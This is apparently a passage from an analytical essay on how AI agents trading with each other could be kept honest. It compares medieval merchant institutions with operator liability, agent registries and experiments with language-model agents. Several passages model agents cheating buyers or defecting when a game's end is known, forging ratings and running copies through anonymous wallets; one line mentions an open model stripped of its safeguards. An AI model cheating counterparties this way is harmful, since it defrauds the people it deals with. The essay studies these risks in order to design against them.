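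The A-corp is quite different from the merchants' mechanisms. It would give agents the legal identity and access to courts that merchants abroad often lacked, but a government would have to create it. Agents that trade through anonymous wallets before it exists, or outside that government's reach, would still need another mechanism.

### One copy, three sets of obligations

An A-corp is only one way to assign responsibility for a copy. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated the same act of copying under three sets of rules. The simulation had sixteen route-planning providers and an exact copy of each provider's planner. Eight customers posted 64 tasks, with payment set aside in advance, and the planners competed for four computing slots.

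Under the first set of rules, each copy was a new supplier. It owned its planning skill, owed the customer the work and received the payment. Under the second, the copy was extra capacity that the original provider licensed out. A temporary program did each task and then disappeared, and the provider received the payment. Under the third, the copy was a successor that took over the original's standing commitments but not its money. The two shared a single duty to complete each task, and whichever one did the work received the payment and released the other from the duty.

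The technical record was identical in all three runs. The same planners found the same routes at the same times, and every task succeeded. But the first and third runs ended with 40 economic participants, while the second ended with 24 and 64 temporary programs that never had an account, so the technical record alone could not show who owed what to whom.

Gurney and Morstatter state that the simulation shows nothing about incentives or efficiency. No task failed, so no customer had to make a claim. The licensing rules put the duty on the temporary program, which has no money and soon disappears, while the payment goes to the provider. That is harmless as long as providers are paid only for verified work. If customers paid in advance, a provider could keep the 10 and leave them with a claim against a program that no longer exists. The successor rules would give a customer two parties to pursue,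 but the simulation doesn't settle what either would owe after a failure.

### When a town answered for its merchants

Medieval merchants often dealt with strangers they could not identify individually. *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange* (Greif 2006) describes how they could trade even if they did not know a stranger's past conduct, did not expect to meet him again and could not warn his future partners. They relied on what Greif calls the community responsibility system, a form of group liability in which a town answered for its merchants' debts.

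Suppose a London merchant bought cloth on credit in Florence and left without paying. The seller would complain to his own court, which would ask London's court to compensate him. If it refused, the Florentine court could seize the goods of any Londoner in Florence. London could then avoid paying only by giving up its trade with Florence.

Greif's draft chapter, *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, argues that shared liability led biased courts to judge fairly. A town's court served its own citizens and had no particular concern for foreigners. But when a citizen cheated a foreigner, the other citizens' goods were at risk, so the court had good reason to make the cheat pay.

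The system also dealt with traders who had no future trade to lose. A merchant on his last voyage might gain by cheating, but his town expected to go on trading after he retired. If ten of its merchants each made 2 per round in Florence, with a discount factor of 0.9, their future trade there was worth 180. The town would rather pay a victim 10 in compensation than lose that trade, and it could recover the 10 from the cheat at home.

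For this to work, strangers had to be able to verify which town a merchant came from. Greif finds that towns set up ways for merchants to prove their personal and communal identity. The towns, which were self-governing communes, also had to be able to discipline their members, and they could because their members knew one another and their courts could legally use force.

By the late thirteenth century the system was declining, at least in the areas Greif studied (his evidence comes mainly from Florence and England). He argues that it undermined itself by encouraging trade, which made merchant communities larger, more numerous and more varied, and so made the system less efficient and harder to sustain politically. In a large town, people know fewer of their fellow merchants, and when there are more towns, it is harder to check where a stranger comes from. A rich merchant whom foreigners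 already trust also gains little from a system that puts his goods at risk for someone else's debts. Territorial law that held individuals responsible for their own debts gradually replaced the system where governments could provide it.

Researchers can't use historical records to separate the effect of a group's shared reputation from the effect of discipline within it. Kimbrough and Rubin (2015), in *Sustaining Group Reputation*, tried to separate them in a laboratory by dividing people into groups and having them play a trust game, in which one player can hand money to another, who decides how much to give back. Partners changed at random, and players knew only which group their partner belonged to. The experiment varied whether players received information about group members' past dealings, and whether members could punish one another.

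When players had that information, good conduct early on led to more gains from trade later, and bad conduct led to fewer. The threat of punishment within the group was enough to discourage bad behaviour. This supports Greif's emphasis on discipline, although the players were people and their groups were created for the experiment.

### One cheat among a thousand copies

An operator that runs many copies of an agent is probably the closest equivalent to a medieval town. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies, and each makes one trade per round for a profit of 2. If any copy cheats, buyers stop dealing with all of them from the next round.

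A single theft brings the operator an extra 8 but costs it the future profits of 1,000 copies. Letting one copy cheat is therefore a net loss unless the operator places almost no value on future profits. The operator loses if its discount factor δ is above 4/1,004, or about 0.004, compared with 0.8 for a lone seller.

If buyers exclude every copy when one cheats, the operator has a strong reason to supervise them all. With δ = 0.9, the future trade of all 1,000 copies is worth 18,000. If there is a 1% chance that some copy will cheat in the next round against the operator's wishes, a check that prevents it is worth 180. If buyers excluded only the copy that cheated, the same check would be worth at most 0.18, or nothing if the operator could replace the copy for free.

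But an operator that plans to cheat has no reason to stop at one theft. If *k* of its *n* copies cheat in the same round, it gains 8*k* and still loses the future trade of all *n*. Honesty then pays only if

δ ≥ 4*k*/(*n* + 4*k*).

The threshold is about 0.29 when 100 of the 1,000 copies cheat, 0.67 when 500 do, and 0.8 again when all of them do. In that last case, the gain and the loss have both grown a thousandfold, so the operator faces the same choice as a lone seller. Linking the copies therefore protects buyers from a stray copy but not from a fraud the operator plans across all of them.

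Greif's towns had a better version of the penalty, because a town could keep its trade by paying compensation, and the amount owed grew with each theft. An operator whose copies all cheat owes 10,000. At δ = 0.9, its future trade is worth 18,000, so it would rather pay, and it ends up with less than it would have earned honestly. Compensation also spares an honest operator from losing all its business over one faulty copy. Compensation doesn't help if the operator values the future too little. At δ = 0.8, its future trade is worth only 8,000, so it would keep the money and leave.

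Copies also tend to fail together. Hadfield and Koh point out that when many firms use copies of one agent, its mistakes may not average out. A town's merchants, by contrast, would rarely all have defaulted in the same week. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of failing to deliver in a round, each failure costs a buyer 10, and the operator has 500 available for claims. If the failures are independent, about ten buyers claim a total of 100 in a round, which the operator can easily pay. If all the copies share one flaw, most rounds produce no claims, but about one in a hundred produces claims of 10,000, and each buyer recovers only 5% of the loss. Average claims per round are the same in both cases. Copying makes a large group cheap to run, but it also makes the group's guarantee less reliable, because group liability works much better when members fail independently.

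Group membership is also harder to enforce. A merchant could not easily leave his town before a dishonest deal, but an operator can run its honest copies under its own name and its dishonest ones through anonymous wallets, like the 337 that a single funder set up on Base. Group liability therefore protects buyers only if they refuse to deal with agents that no known group will answer for, or demand better terms from those agents.

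A group could also consist of everyone who uses the same model, with the developer answering for them all. The developer is usually easy to identify, and it can retrain a model that behaves badly. If the developer hosts the model, it can also cut off an operator. It has much less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Arbel and colleagues mention a version of one of OpenAI's open models that users had stripped of most of its safeguards.

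A group this large would also have the problem that Greif describes in growing towns. Careful operators would face higher prices or lose trade because of dishonest operators they had never heard of. It makes more sense for the developer to answer for faults that appear no matter who runs the model, and for the operator to answer for how it instructed and supervised its agents. But when a single trade goes wrong, the buyer may be unable to tell whether the developer or the operator is responsible.

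### Liability for acts nobody foresaw

Hadfield and Koh raise a legal objection to making people answer for everything their AI agents do. Few legal systems hold someone liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent. Even strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, has exceptions for unforeseeable behaviour. The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, usually makes a principal liable only for acts within the authority they gave or appeared to give. If an AI agent is told only to make a million dollars, it is hard to say where that authority ends.

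Arbel and colleagues partly agree. They think that punishing owners for harm they could not practically prevent would be unfair and deter nothing. They would make the A-corp liable regardless of what its owner could foresee, and the owner liable only for its own fault. Hadfield and Koh also consider legal personhood for agents, and note that it would require agents to have assets a court could seize. The A-corp's liability therefore protects victims only up to the amount of the company's capital.

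Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would rely less on penalties. They use agency law to identify harms, then look for ways to prevent them in software. One way is the API, the interface through which a program can make only the requests that a service allows. Another is training, which they think should include the duties of loyalty that a human representative owes. An agent that can't spend more than $100 needs no penalty to stop it from spending $1,000. Such limits protect principals well, but they do less for a buyer who has paid in advance, because an agent can take the money and fail to deliver without exceeding its limits.

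Courts may also care less that an act was unforeseen when a customer has relied on a promise. Desai and Riedl cite the case of Air Canada, which had to answer for a price its chatbot had promised a passenger, even though the airline did not want to offer it.

Hadfield and Koh's objection is weaker in a marketplace that operators choose to join, because the market can require them to repay buyers, whatever the cause, as a condition of trading there. An operator with 1,000 copies can't foresee which one will fail, but it can estimate from experience how many will, and include the cost in its prices or buy insurance. Medieval towns paid for debts they had neither ordered nor foreseen because they wanted to keep trading, and an operator could accept the same terms for the same reason. The objection still stands for people harmed by an agent they never dealt with, since they have no such contract.

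### Selling a good name

So far we have assumed that whoever built a record still controls it. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents should be able to trade their records, creating what the economist Steven Tadelis calls a market for reputation. The chance to sell a good record could give a trader who is about to leave the market a reason to stay honest, just as a merchant's town gave him one on his last voyage.

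In the running example with δ = 0.95, a newcomer gives up profits worth about 9 during its probation, so an honest newcomer should be willing to pay about 9 for an established name that lets it skip probation. A seller that finishes its last job and then sells its name earns 2 + 9, or about 11. If it cheats on that job, it earns 10 and its name becomes worthless. The chance to sell its name therefore gives a seller that would otherwise cheat on its last job a reason to do the work.

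But a thief can outbid the honest newcomer, because it would pay up to 10 for the same name, the amount it can take from the next customer. The retiring seller then gets its 10 after all, and the thief robs the customer instead.

If customers knew that a name had been sold, they could protect themselves by treating the new owner as a newcomer. But the name would then be worth nothing to a buyer, so a retiring seller couldn't sell it. The prospect of selling a name therefore keeps departing sellers honest only if customers still trust the name after it changes hands, and a thief who takes the name can exploit that same trust.

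Agents' names are particularly easy to sell in secret. Whoever has a wallet's private key controls the wallet, and an operator can hand over a copy of the key without leaving any public trace. The A-corp registry would record a change of owner. But an owner could keep the company and replace a careful model with a cheaper one, and customers would still see the good record earned by the old model.

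## Can agents punish a cheat together without kinship or a shared community?

In the running example, a boycott by all ten buyers deters cheating far better than a boycott by the victim alone. Such multilateral punishment, in which traders other than the victim also refuse to deal with a known cheat, is demanding because the other nine buyers must hear of the offence, agree that it was one, and turn away a seller that has not harmed them. The most closely argued historical case of this is a group of Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean.

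### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders came from North Africa west of Egypt and from Muslim Sicily and Spain. Historians know about them from papers kept in the Geniza, a synagogue storeroom in Fustat, now part of Cairo, for discarded papers that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about the eleventh-century traders, most of them letters between merchants and factors.

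A merchant in Fustat could send goods to a factor in Palermo instead of making the voyage himself, but the factor could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) argues that the traders dealt with this by forming a "coalition" in which members hired one another as factors, shared news about each other's conduct, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) rejects this account. It also quotes a further rule from Greif's earlier work, under which a factor who cheated a known cheat did not count as a cheat himself.

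*The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) discusses in detail several cases from the letters that fit this description. Traders accused Abun ben Sadaqa, in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abun complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote elsewhere that nobody in the region would go into business with him. When a merchant in Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yahya money withheld it.

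Khalluf ben Musa, in Palermo, was more careful. He had sold another merchant's pepper cheaply, then got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with that merchant, although the law did not require it and he planned to do less business with him. Greif concludes that Khalluf was protecting his reputation with everyone else.

### What it costs to keep a factor honest

In Greif's model, all factors are equally inclined to cheat, and merchants feel no loyalty to one another. A merchant keeps his factor honest by paying him enough that keeping the job is worth more to him than stealing once.

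Here is a simplified version. A factor holds goods worth 10 and earns *W* per voyage. A factor with a clean record always finds work, and one without work earns nothing. Let *c* be the chance, each voyage, that a known cheat finds a merchant who takes him on as if nothing had happened. An honest career is worth *W*/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 10 now and may later get the same career back, so honesty pays when

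*W* ≥ 10 × (1 − δ + δ*c*).

Suppose δ = 0.9 and a factor could steal 10. If nobody ever rehires a cheat, the merchant can keep him honest by paying him 1 per voyage. The wage needed rises to 5.5 if a cheat has an even chance of finding work each voyage, and to 10 if he is certain to find it.

The seller in the running example earns 2 per trade, so at δ = 0.9 a boycott keeps it honest only if a known cheat has less than a one-in-nine chance of getting back into business each round. A cheat that can take a new name for free is certain to get back in.

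This explains why a boycott deters cheating, but not why an uninvolved merchant would join one. Greif argues that a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose that after one voyage in five, merchant and factor part for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as a bankruptcy or a change in trade routes. A factor with a clean record finds another merchant, so pay of 1 is still enough to keep him honest. A known cheat whom nobody else will hire gets no more work, so his next voyage counts for only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the present one, and keeping him honest takes pay of 2.8. Even a merchant who cares nothing for the victim therefore saves 1.8 per voyage by hiring the factor with the clean record.

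The argument is circular, as Greif recognises. A cheat costs more to hire only because merchants expect one another to refuse him. If they expect everyone except the victim to go on hiring him, he costs no more than any other factor, so nobody else has a reason to turn him away. Both sets of expectations sustain themselves. Greif argues that culture led the Maghribis to hold the first and the merchants of Genoa the second.

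The traders often acted as factors for each other without pay, so their relations were less like employment than in Greif's model. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants*, models these "formal friendships" and shows why unpaid service could make sense. The wage in Greif's model can then represent whatever a factor gained from the relationship, including services in return.

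The same logic could work among AI agents that sell services. If a known cheat cuts its price to win back buyers, they should be more wary. At a price of 9 for work that costs 8, it earns 1 by being honest and 9 by cheating, so it needs a discount factor of at least about 0.89 to stay honest, compared with 0.8 at full price.

Greif assumes that an offence reveals nothing about a factor's character, but a program that has cheated may well cheat again if it runs on the same model with the same instructions. This may also give buyers a simpler reason to avoid it, because they don't have to guess what other buyers will do. However, the operator can change the model or the instructions, and a buyer usually can't tell whether this has happened.

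### The dispute over the evidence

Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders relied on courts much as European merchants did. They could go to Jewish courts, and to Muslim ones if those failed. Jewish court officials sometimes reserved the right to hand a debtor over to the Muslim authorities, who in some disputes sent soldiers to make debtors pay. The Geniza scholar S. D. Goitein described informal cooperation between friends as the main pattern of international trade, but Edwards and Ogilvie point out that he also found that friends who cooperated this way usually had formal partnerships too. These contracts set out each partner's investment and share of the profits, and the dates when accounts were due.

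Greif replies that he never denied the traders used courts, but he doubts that a court could keep a distant factor honest. In the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, he counts only four lawsuits over factors in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. He also disputes their reading of individual letters. They think Abun was accused in a court of law, but the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. Yahya's accuser went to court several times without result, then threatened to publicise the affair as far away as Jerusalem.

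The two sides also disagree about how closed the group was. Edwards and Ogilvie point to Muslim factors and partners, but Greif finds only six to ten of them among at least 550 associates, or less than 2%. In Genoa, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18% of the money that went abroad through factors between 1155 and 1164. Greif also estimates that about 15% of the content of the Maghribi letters discusses other traders' behaviour. By contrast, a historian who worked through thousands of letters in a sixteenth-century Genoese archive found none that gave outsiders the details of a deal, though the archive's later date makes this a loose comparison.

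Greif seems to me to have the better argument about Abun and Yahya, because people outside the original dispute did withdraw their business or money. His count of lawsuits is less convincing, because the Geniza papers survived by chance and don't show how often traders went to court. In a later version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts, so the two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests.

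The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein offers a third reading in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019). She uses more than 200 of the letters to reconstruct the traders as a network held together by key intermediaries. In such a network, news could reach distant ports through a few well-connected merchants, so the traders did not all need to know one another.

On all three readings of the Maghribi case, the traders knew whom they were dealing with, so it offers no precedent for a boycott among anonymous wallets. It also gives little reason to choose between boycotts and courts. Greif himself thinks courts made offences public, helped define them, and settled simple debts that would otherwise have led to costly boycotts. Operators with known names could also use both.

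Bernstein's reading may not be the most useful one for agents, even though their payments also pass through a small number of hubs. Her intermediaries carried news about other people, but the largest x402 hubs receive the money, so they would be passing on complaints about themselves.

### What the community supplied

News of cheating is probably the easiest part of community life to replace. A buyer's agent can report a bad seller with almost no effort, even when only 10 cents is at stake. But the victim may have a reason to keep quiet. Greif points out that a merchant who hoped to win compensation in court did better if the factor who cheated him kept working and could pay. A seller could exploit the same motive today by offering refunds only to buyers who don't complain publicly.

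Shared standards are harder to replace. Khalluf feared that people would suspect him when he sold the pepper cheaply, so he evidently knew how other traders would judge a low price. Agents may disagree about whether a data seller who sends last week's figures has cheated. If half the buyers think that is acceptable, the seller keeps half its future trade, and the discount factor needed to keep it honest rises from 0.8 to about 0.89.

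Community life also made it hard to leave the network. Yahya was liable for his late father's debts as well as his own. Marriage could also extend the network. Maghribis who settled in Egypt married into local Jewish trading families, which let them shift more of their business to the Syrian coast, where those families already traded. Agents have no relatives, so an operator's stake, or its liability for all copies of its agent, has to make leaving hard instead.

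The Maghribis also held one another's money. Greif finds that 71% of the traders who appear repeatedly worked both as merchants and as factors, compared with 21% in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. A trader who cheated could therefore lose what others owed him, as happened to Yahya. Most agent payments are immediate and run in one direction, so a cheated buyer usually has no money of the seller's to withhold. Operators could give buyers that leverage by settling accounts monthly, or by having agents buy from the same firms they sell to.

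### How little information is enough?

Edwards and Ogilvie note that group punishment needs much more information than punishment between two regular partners, because accurate news has to reach the whole group quickly. But the economist Michihiro Kandori proved in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that, in theory, a community can punish cheats with almost no information.

In one of his results, traders meet at random, can't recognise one another and never exchange news. Everyone cooperates until a partner cheats them, and from then on they cheat every partner they meet. One theft creates a victim who cheats others, and those victims do the same, until the wave of cheating comes back to the person who started it. This threat can keep everyone honest if they are patient enough and if cooperating with a cheat is costly enough. (Without that cost, a victim might go on cooperating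 to slow the collapse.)

The threat works slowly and, once triggered, ends honest trade for good. In a community of 1,000, the number of cheats roughly doubles each round at first, so most of the community is cheating after about ten rounds. In that time the original cheat can expect to rob nearly ten honest partners. A single accidental failure would set off the same collapse, and real agents fail too often for a market to depend on this threat.

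Kandori also proved that a simple label is enough to avoid the collapse. Each trader is labeled as in good or bad standing, and partners see only each other's labels. A cheat must accept a fixed number of rounds of bad treatment before his label is cleared. Honest traders don't have to know what he did or to whom, but he must be unable to drop the label, and someone must update it honestly.

### Experiments with gossiping agents

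In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would punish cheats when they could discuss those cheats with each other. Nine agents played a donation game for 36 rounds. In each round, a donor could pay 1 to give a recipient 5, and agents took turns in the two roles. No pair met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor directly.

In some runs, the recipient then posted a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent could read all earlier messages. The agents were prompted to maximise their own long-term payoff and given a discount factor, usually 0.99. Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation in a game without a fixed end if the discount factor is at least 1/5, the ratio of the donor's cost to the recipient's benefit.

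The percentages below show how often donors gave. In the "open-ended" runs, the agents believed that the game would continue indefinitely.

| Model | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
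| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model when the game had no fixed end. When the agents knew which round was the last, gossip made almost no difference to the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the upper half of the table). A donor in the last round has no reputation left to protect, so a self-interested donor gives nothing. Donors in the round before can foresee this, so they have no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. GPT-4o mini cooperated anyway, which benefits its partners but makes it easy to exploit.

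In these results, some agents weigh future losses as the running example assumes, at least when the prompt includes the goal and the discount factor. Explaining one choice, DeepSeek's reasoning model compared the 1 it would save by refusing with the repeated gifts of 5 it would lose. Newer models have replaced most of those tested. Zhu and colleagues found that the stronger reasoners were more sensitive to incentives, so newer agents may be quicker to cheat when they expect a market or an identity to close soon.

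Gossip worked less reliably in other games. When both partners had to decide at the same time whether to help each other, Llama 4 Maverick agents helped only 17% of the time with gossip. In an investment game, Kimi-K2 agents invested nothing with or without gossip. The test most like the running example had six sellers, who chose between high and low quality, and six buyers, who could post reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, sellers chose high quality 99% of the time with gossip and 11% without it. But o4-mini sellers chose it 82% of the time even without gossip.

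The experiments also supplied much of what a community would have to provide. Names were permanent, no agent could leave and return, and each message reached everyone. A shared standard also mattered, since cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1 without telling the agents which was good. The agents evidently relied on words such as "praise" and "criticism", whose meaning they had already learned from human writing.

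Some earlier experiments included agents designed to be altruistic, which makes it hard to tell whether the others would have cooperated without them. The problem is more serious for programs that learn only by trial and error. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such learners did not develop cooperation unless researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra reward. The paper also reports training a single newcomer to join a population that already followed fixed rules for judging others. With standard training methods, the newcomer ended up treating everyone alike. With the paper's new method, it learned to tell good partners from bad and earned 99% of what full cooperation would have brought. This suggests that an agent can learn to fit into a community that punishes cheats, but it doesn't show how such a community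 would start.

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) varied how far opinions spread among similar learners, from no sharing to the whole population, and found that this affected cooperation in both games tested. But each agent's reputation counted directly towards its reward. Unlike an operator interested only in profit, the agents therefore had a reason to value a good name even when it brought no trade.

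### False accusations

A boycott based on gossip gives accusers a lot of power. In the running example with δ = 0.9, a seller's future trade is worth 18, so it would pay up to 18 to stop a buyer from posting a false complaint about a job priced at 10. Frequent false complaints also remove the reason to be honest. If an honest seller's chance of being wrongly boycotted is more than one in nine each round, its effective discount factor drops below 0.8, and it earns more by taking the money and leaving.

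Zhu and colleagues saw false reports even when no agents were set up to lie. One agent built on Qwen3 condemned a donor for refusing to give when the donor had given. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor that had given nothing. Cooperation remained high in many runs despite such errors. In another test, two attackers always refused to give, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents compared the accusations with their own experience and so still earned more than the attackers. In a larger market, though, a buyer will often have no experience with the seller, and one person can operate far more than two accusers.

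The Maghribis could judge an accuser by his own record. The leader of the North African Jewish community reassured Yahya that his opponent had made such claims before and that people remembered them. An agent with a new wallet has no record to check, so buyers should give its complaints little weight. But honest newcomers will then find it harder to be taken seriously when someone cheats them.

Abun cleared himself of the embezzlement charge but had little success in keeping or extending his network of associates, according to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes. The rule that it was not wrong to cheat a cheat would be particularly dangerous for agents, because a false accusation would give every other agent permission to rob the accused.

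Asking several agents to judge a complaint protects a buyer from false reports better than asking one only if the agents don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of nine agents misjudges a complaint 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in 1,000 complaints. If all nine run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, just like a single agent, and a cheat can fool all nine with any wording that fools one.

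Agents on the same model may still disagree if they have seen different evidence or have different instructions. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues don't show how independent such agents' judgments are, because each main comparison used one model for all its agents. Some agreement is useful. Wu cites theoretical work in which no cooperative norm is stable when people form their opinions of one another independently. So ideally, agents would share a standard of what counts as cheating but check the facts separately, using different models where possible.

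### When the cheat is too big to boycott

A merchant served his own interests by refusing to hire a cheat, but when merchants boycotted a powerful ruler, each could gain by continuing to trade with him. Greif argued this with Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast in 1994 and returns to the argument in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

A modern marketplace for agents could be in the ruler's position. Suppose it has room for 100 sellers a round, earns 2 from each, and has 50 more waiting to join. If it confiscates 10 from one seller and that seller leaves, another takes its place, so the theft costs the marketplace nothing. If everyone leaves, it loses 200 a round.

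Suppose everyone does leave, and one seller then considers returning. With δ = 0.9, that seller's business is worth 20 to the marketplace, which has no replacement for it and so won't rob it for 10. The boycott therefore makes it safe for a seller to return. Up to 100 sellers could return on those terms, and the other 50 would then harm only themselves by staying away.

Merchants therefore needed a guild that could punish its own members. The guild also had to decide when an embargo was justified, because agreements were often ambiguous and news was slow. Merchants sometimes managed without a formal organization. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders a 10% tariff instead of the usual 5%, and the Maghribis sent their goods to Tunisia until he gave in a year later. But that tariff was public and affected all of them, which made it easier to resist than a ruler who robbed a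 few merchants at a time.

Sellers' agents could follow a boycott automatically by checking a shared list before each trade. This would coordinate the boycott but not enforce it, because an operator can remove the check when it becomes expensive. An association of operators could require a deposit from each member and confiscate it if the member broke the boycott. Competition law may prevent this, though, because an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone can be illegal. The association would also have a merchant guild's power over its members, and could use it to make them boycott a marketplace merely for admitting cheaper sellers.

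## Can records of past conduct be trusted?

Buyers who have never met any of a seller's past customers can still learn of the seller's misconduct from a written record, but only if they can believe the record. A thief has good reason to forge a record that persuades a buyer to pay in advance.

### What merchants knew about their debtors

Europe between about 1200 and 1650 relied largely on credit, because there were never enough coins. *Pre-Modern Credit Networks and the Limits of Reputation* (Kadens, 2015) mentions a fifteenth-century English firm that sold wool on credit in eleven of every twelve transactions. In 1424 the estate of the wool dealer William Lynn was worth £4,842. Other people owed him about £3,027 of that, and he owed about £1,637.

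When a seller gives credit, the buyer can cheat, so the seller needs to know whether the buyer usually pays. Many accounts of private trade, including Greif's, assume that merchants behaved honestly to protect their reputations. Kadens argues that reputation influenced lending but didn't reliably reflect whether a merchant had paid on time. She adds that plenty of merchants cheated and went on doing business very successfully.

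Kadens argues that people had a broader idea of what it meant to keep a promise, so default was not a yes-or-no matter. She adds that lenders had confidence in a whole community of people who owed one another money, and that they could take a debtor to a secular or church court. She calls the argument preliminary because much of the archival work remains to be done. If she is right, a score that counted only late payments would have been a poor guide to whom merchants trusted.

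The surviving documents are also a biased sample. Disputes over debts left many records, while shopkeepers often didn't write down cash sales. Any archive made up mostly of complaints is biased in the same way.

In 1841, Lewis Tappan founded the Mercantile Agency in New York, one of the first companies to sell information about debtors. City wholesalers subscribed to learn whether a distant storekeeper was a safe customer. Local lawyers supplied most of the reports, and the agency rewarded them mainly by sending them debts to collect. The lawyers often relied on hearsay about a man's habits, family and property. They lost little if a report was wrong, and a storekeeper who couldn't see his entry had no good way to correct it.

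### What makes a record useful

A record is useful only if it concerns a trade that really took place. Otherwise a seller can fabricate good reviews, and a rival can fabricate complaints. The reporter also has to be independent of the seller, because a thousand good reviews from wallets that one operator controls contain no more information than one review.

Records must be comparable too. If a buyer's software averages a 4 out of 5 with a 4 out of 100, the result is meaningless. Finally, faking or erasing a record must cost sellers more than it earns them. If a seller can forge a good record for a cent and use it to collect much more in advance, buyers would be better off ignoring such records.

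### What the agent registries record

ERC-8004, the proposed standard that gives agents lasting names, is the largest attempt so far to provide records of past conduct without a central company. It has three parts, which run separately on each blockchain.

The identity registry gives each agent a token, which its owner can sell. The token links to a file that describes the agent, its services and how to reach it. The reputation registry lets customers rate an agent with a number and up to two free-form labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". The contract stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but anyone else can, without showing that they ever bought anything. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, which stays visible but is marked as withdrawn.

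The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the job and stake money on the answer, or supply a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly. It could be the most informative of the three registries, but it had no confirmed use on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every event in the other two registries on three blockchains, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. It reports 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

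| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

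Most registered agents are little more than reserved names. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a descriptive file, and 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the agents. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but tens of thousands of them shared the same sentence describing a trading agent. The 3%, 4% and 15% in the table overstate the share of working agents, because they include every agent that declared a service address, whether or not the service did anything useful.

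Some of the bulk registration is innocent, because a platform can register identities for its customers before they have anything to sell. Nookplot, a platform on Base, registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

### Testing the ratings

The ratings do badly on every condition. Few can be tied to a real trade, since at least 98.7% on each chain had neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone a payment of the type that x402 uses. The rest can't have paid the agents they rated through x402 from the same wallet, though some may have paid in another way.

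The numbers are not comparable either. On Ethereum, ratings labeled "review" had a median of 4, yet a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers were probably scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, hundreds of entries recorded an agent's revenue in the rating field. Among 159 agents rated on both Base and BNB Smart Chain, scores on the two chains were essentially uncorrelated.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the contract accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating moves the average to any target τ if its value is

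(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but forging a good record would still take few false ratings. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four false ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needed only one extra 100 to reach 90.

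On Base, that costs about a quarter of a cent. Xiong and colleagues compare this with the payments each agent had received, which had a median of $0.70, or 259 times as much. That median covers only agents with at least one payment traceable to them, and past income isn't quite what a thief could take next. Still, the gap is so wide that a more careful estimate would hardly change the conclusion.

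### How certain are the Sybil figures?

A Sybil attack uses many false identities to influence ratings, votes or records. Xiong and colleagues looked for such attacks by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet needs a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and someone has to send it. If one account first funded several reviewers' wallets, directly or through a chain of other wallets, the researchers flagged those reviewers as a possible coordinated group. They applied the same rule across the three blockchains.

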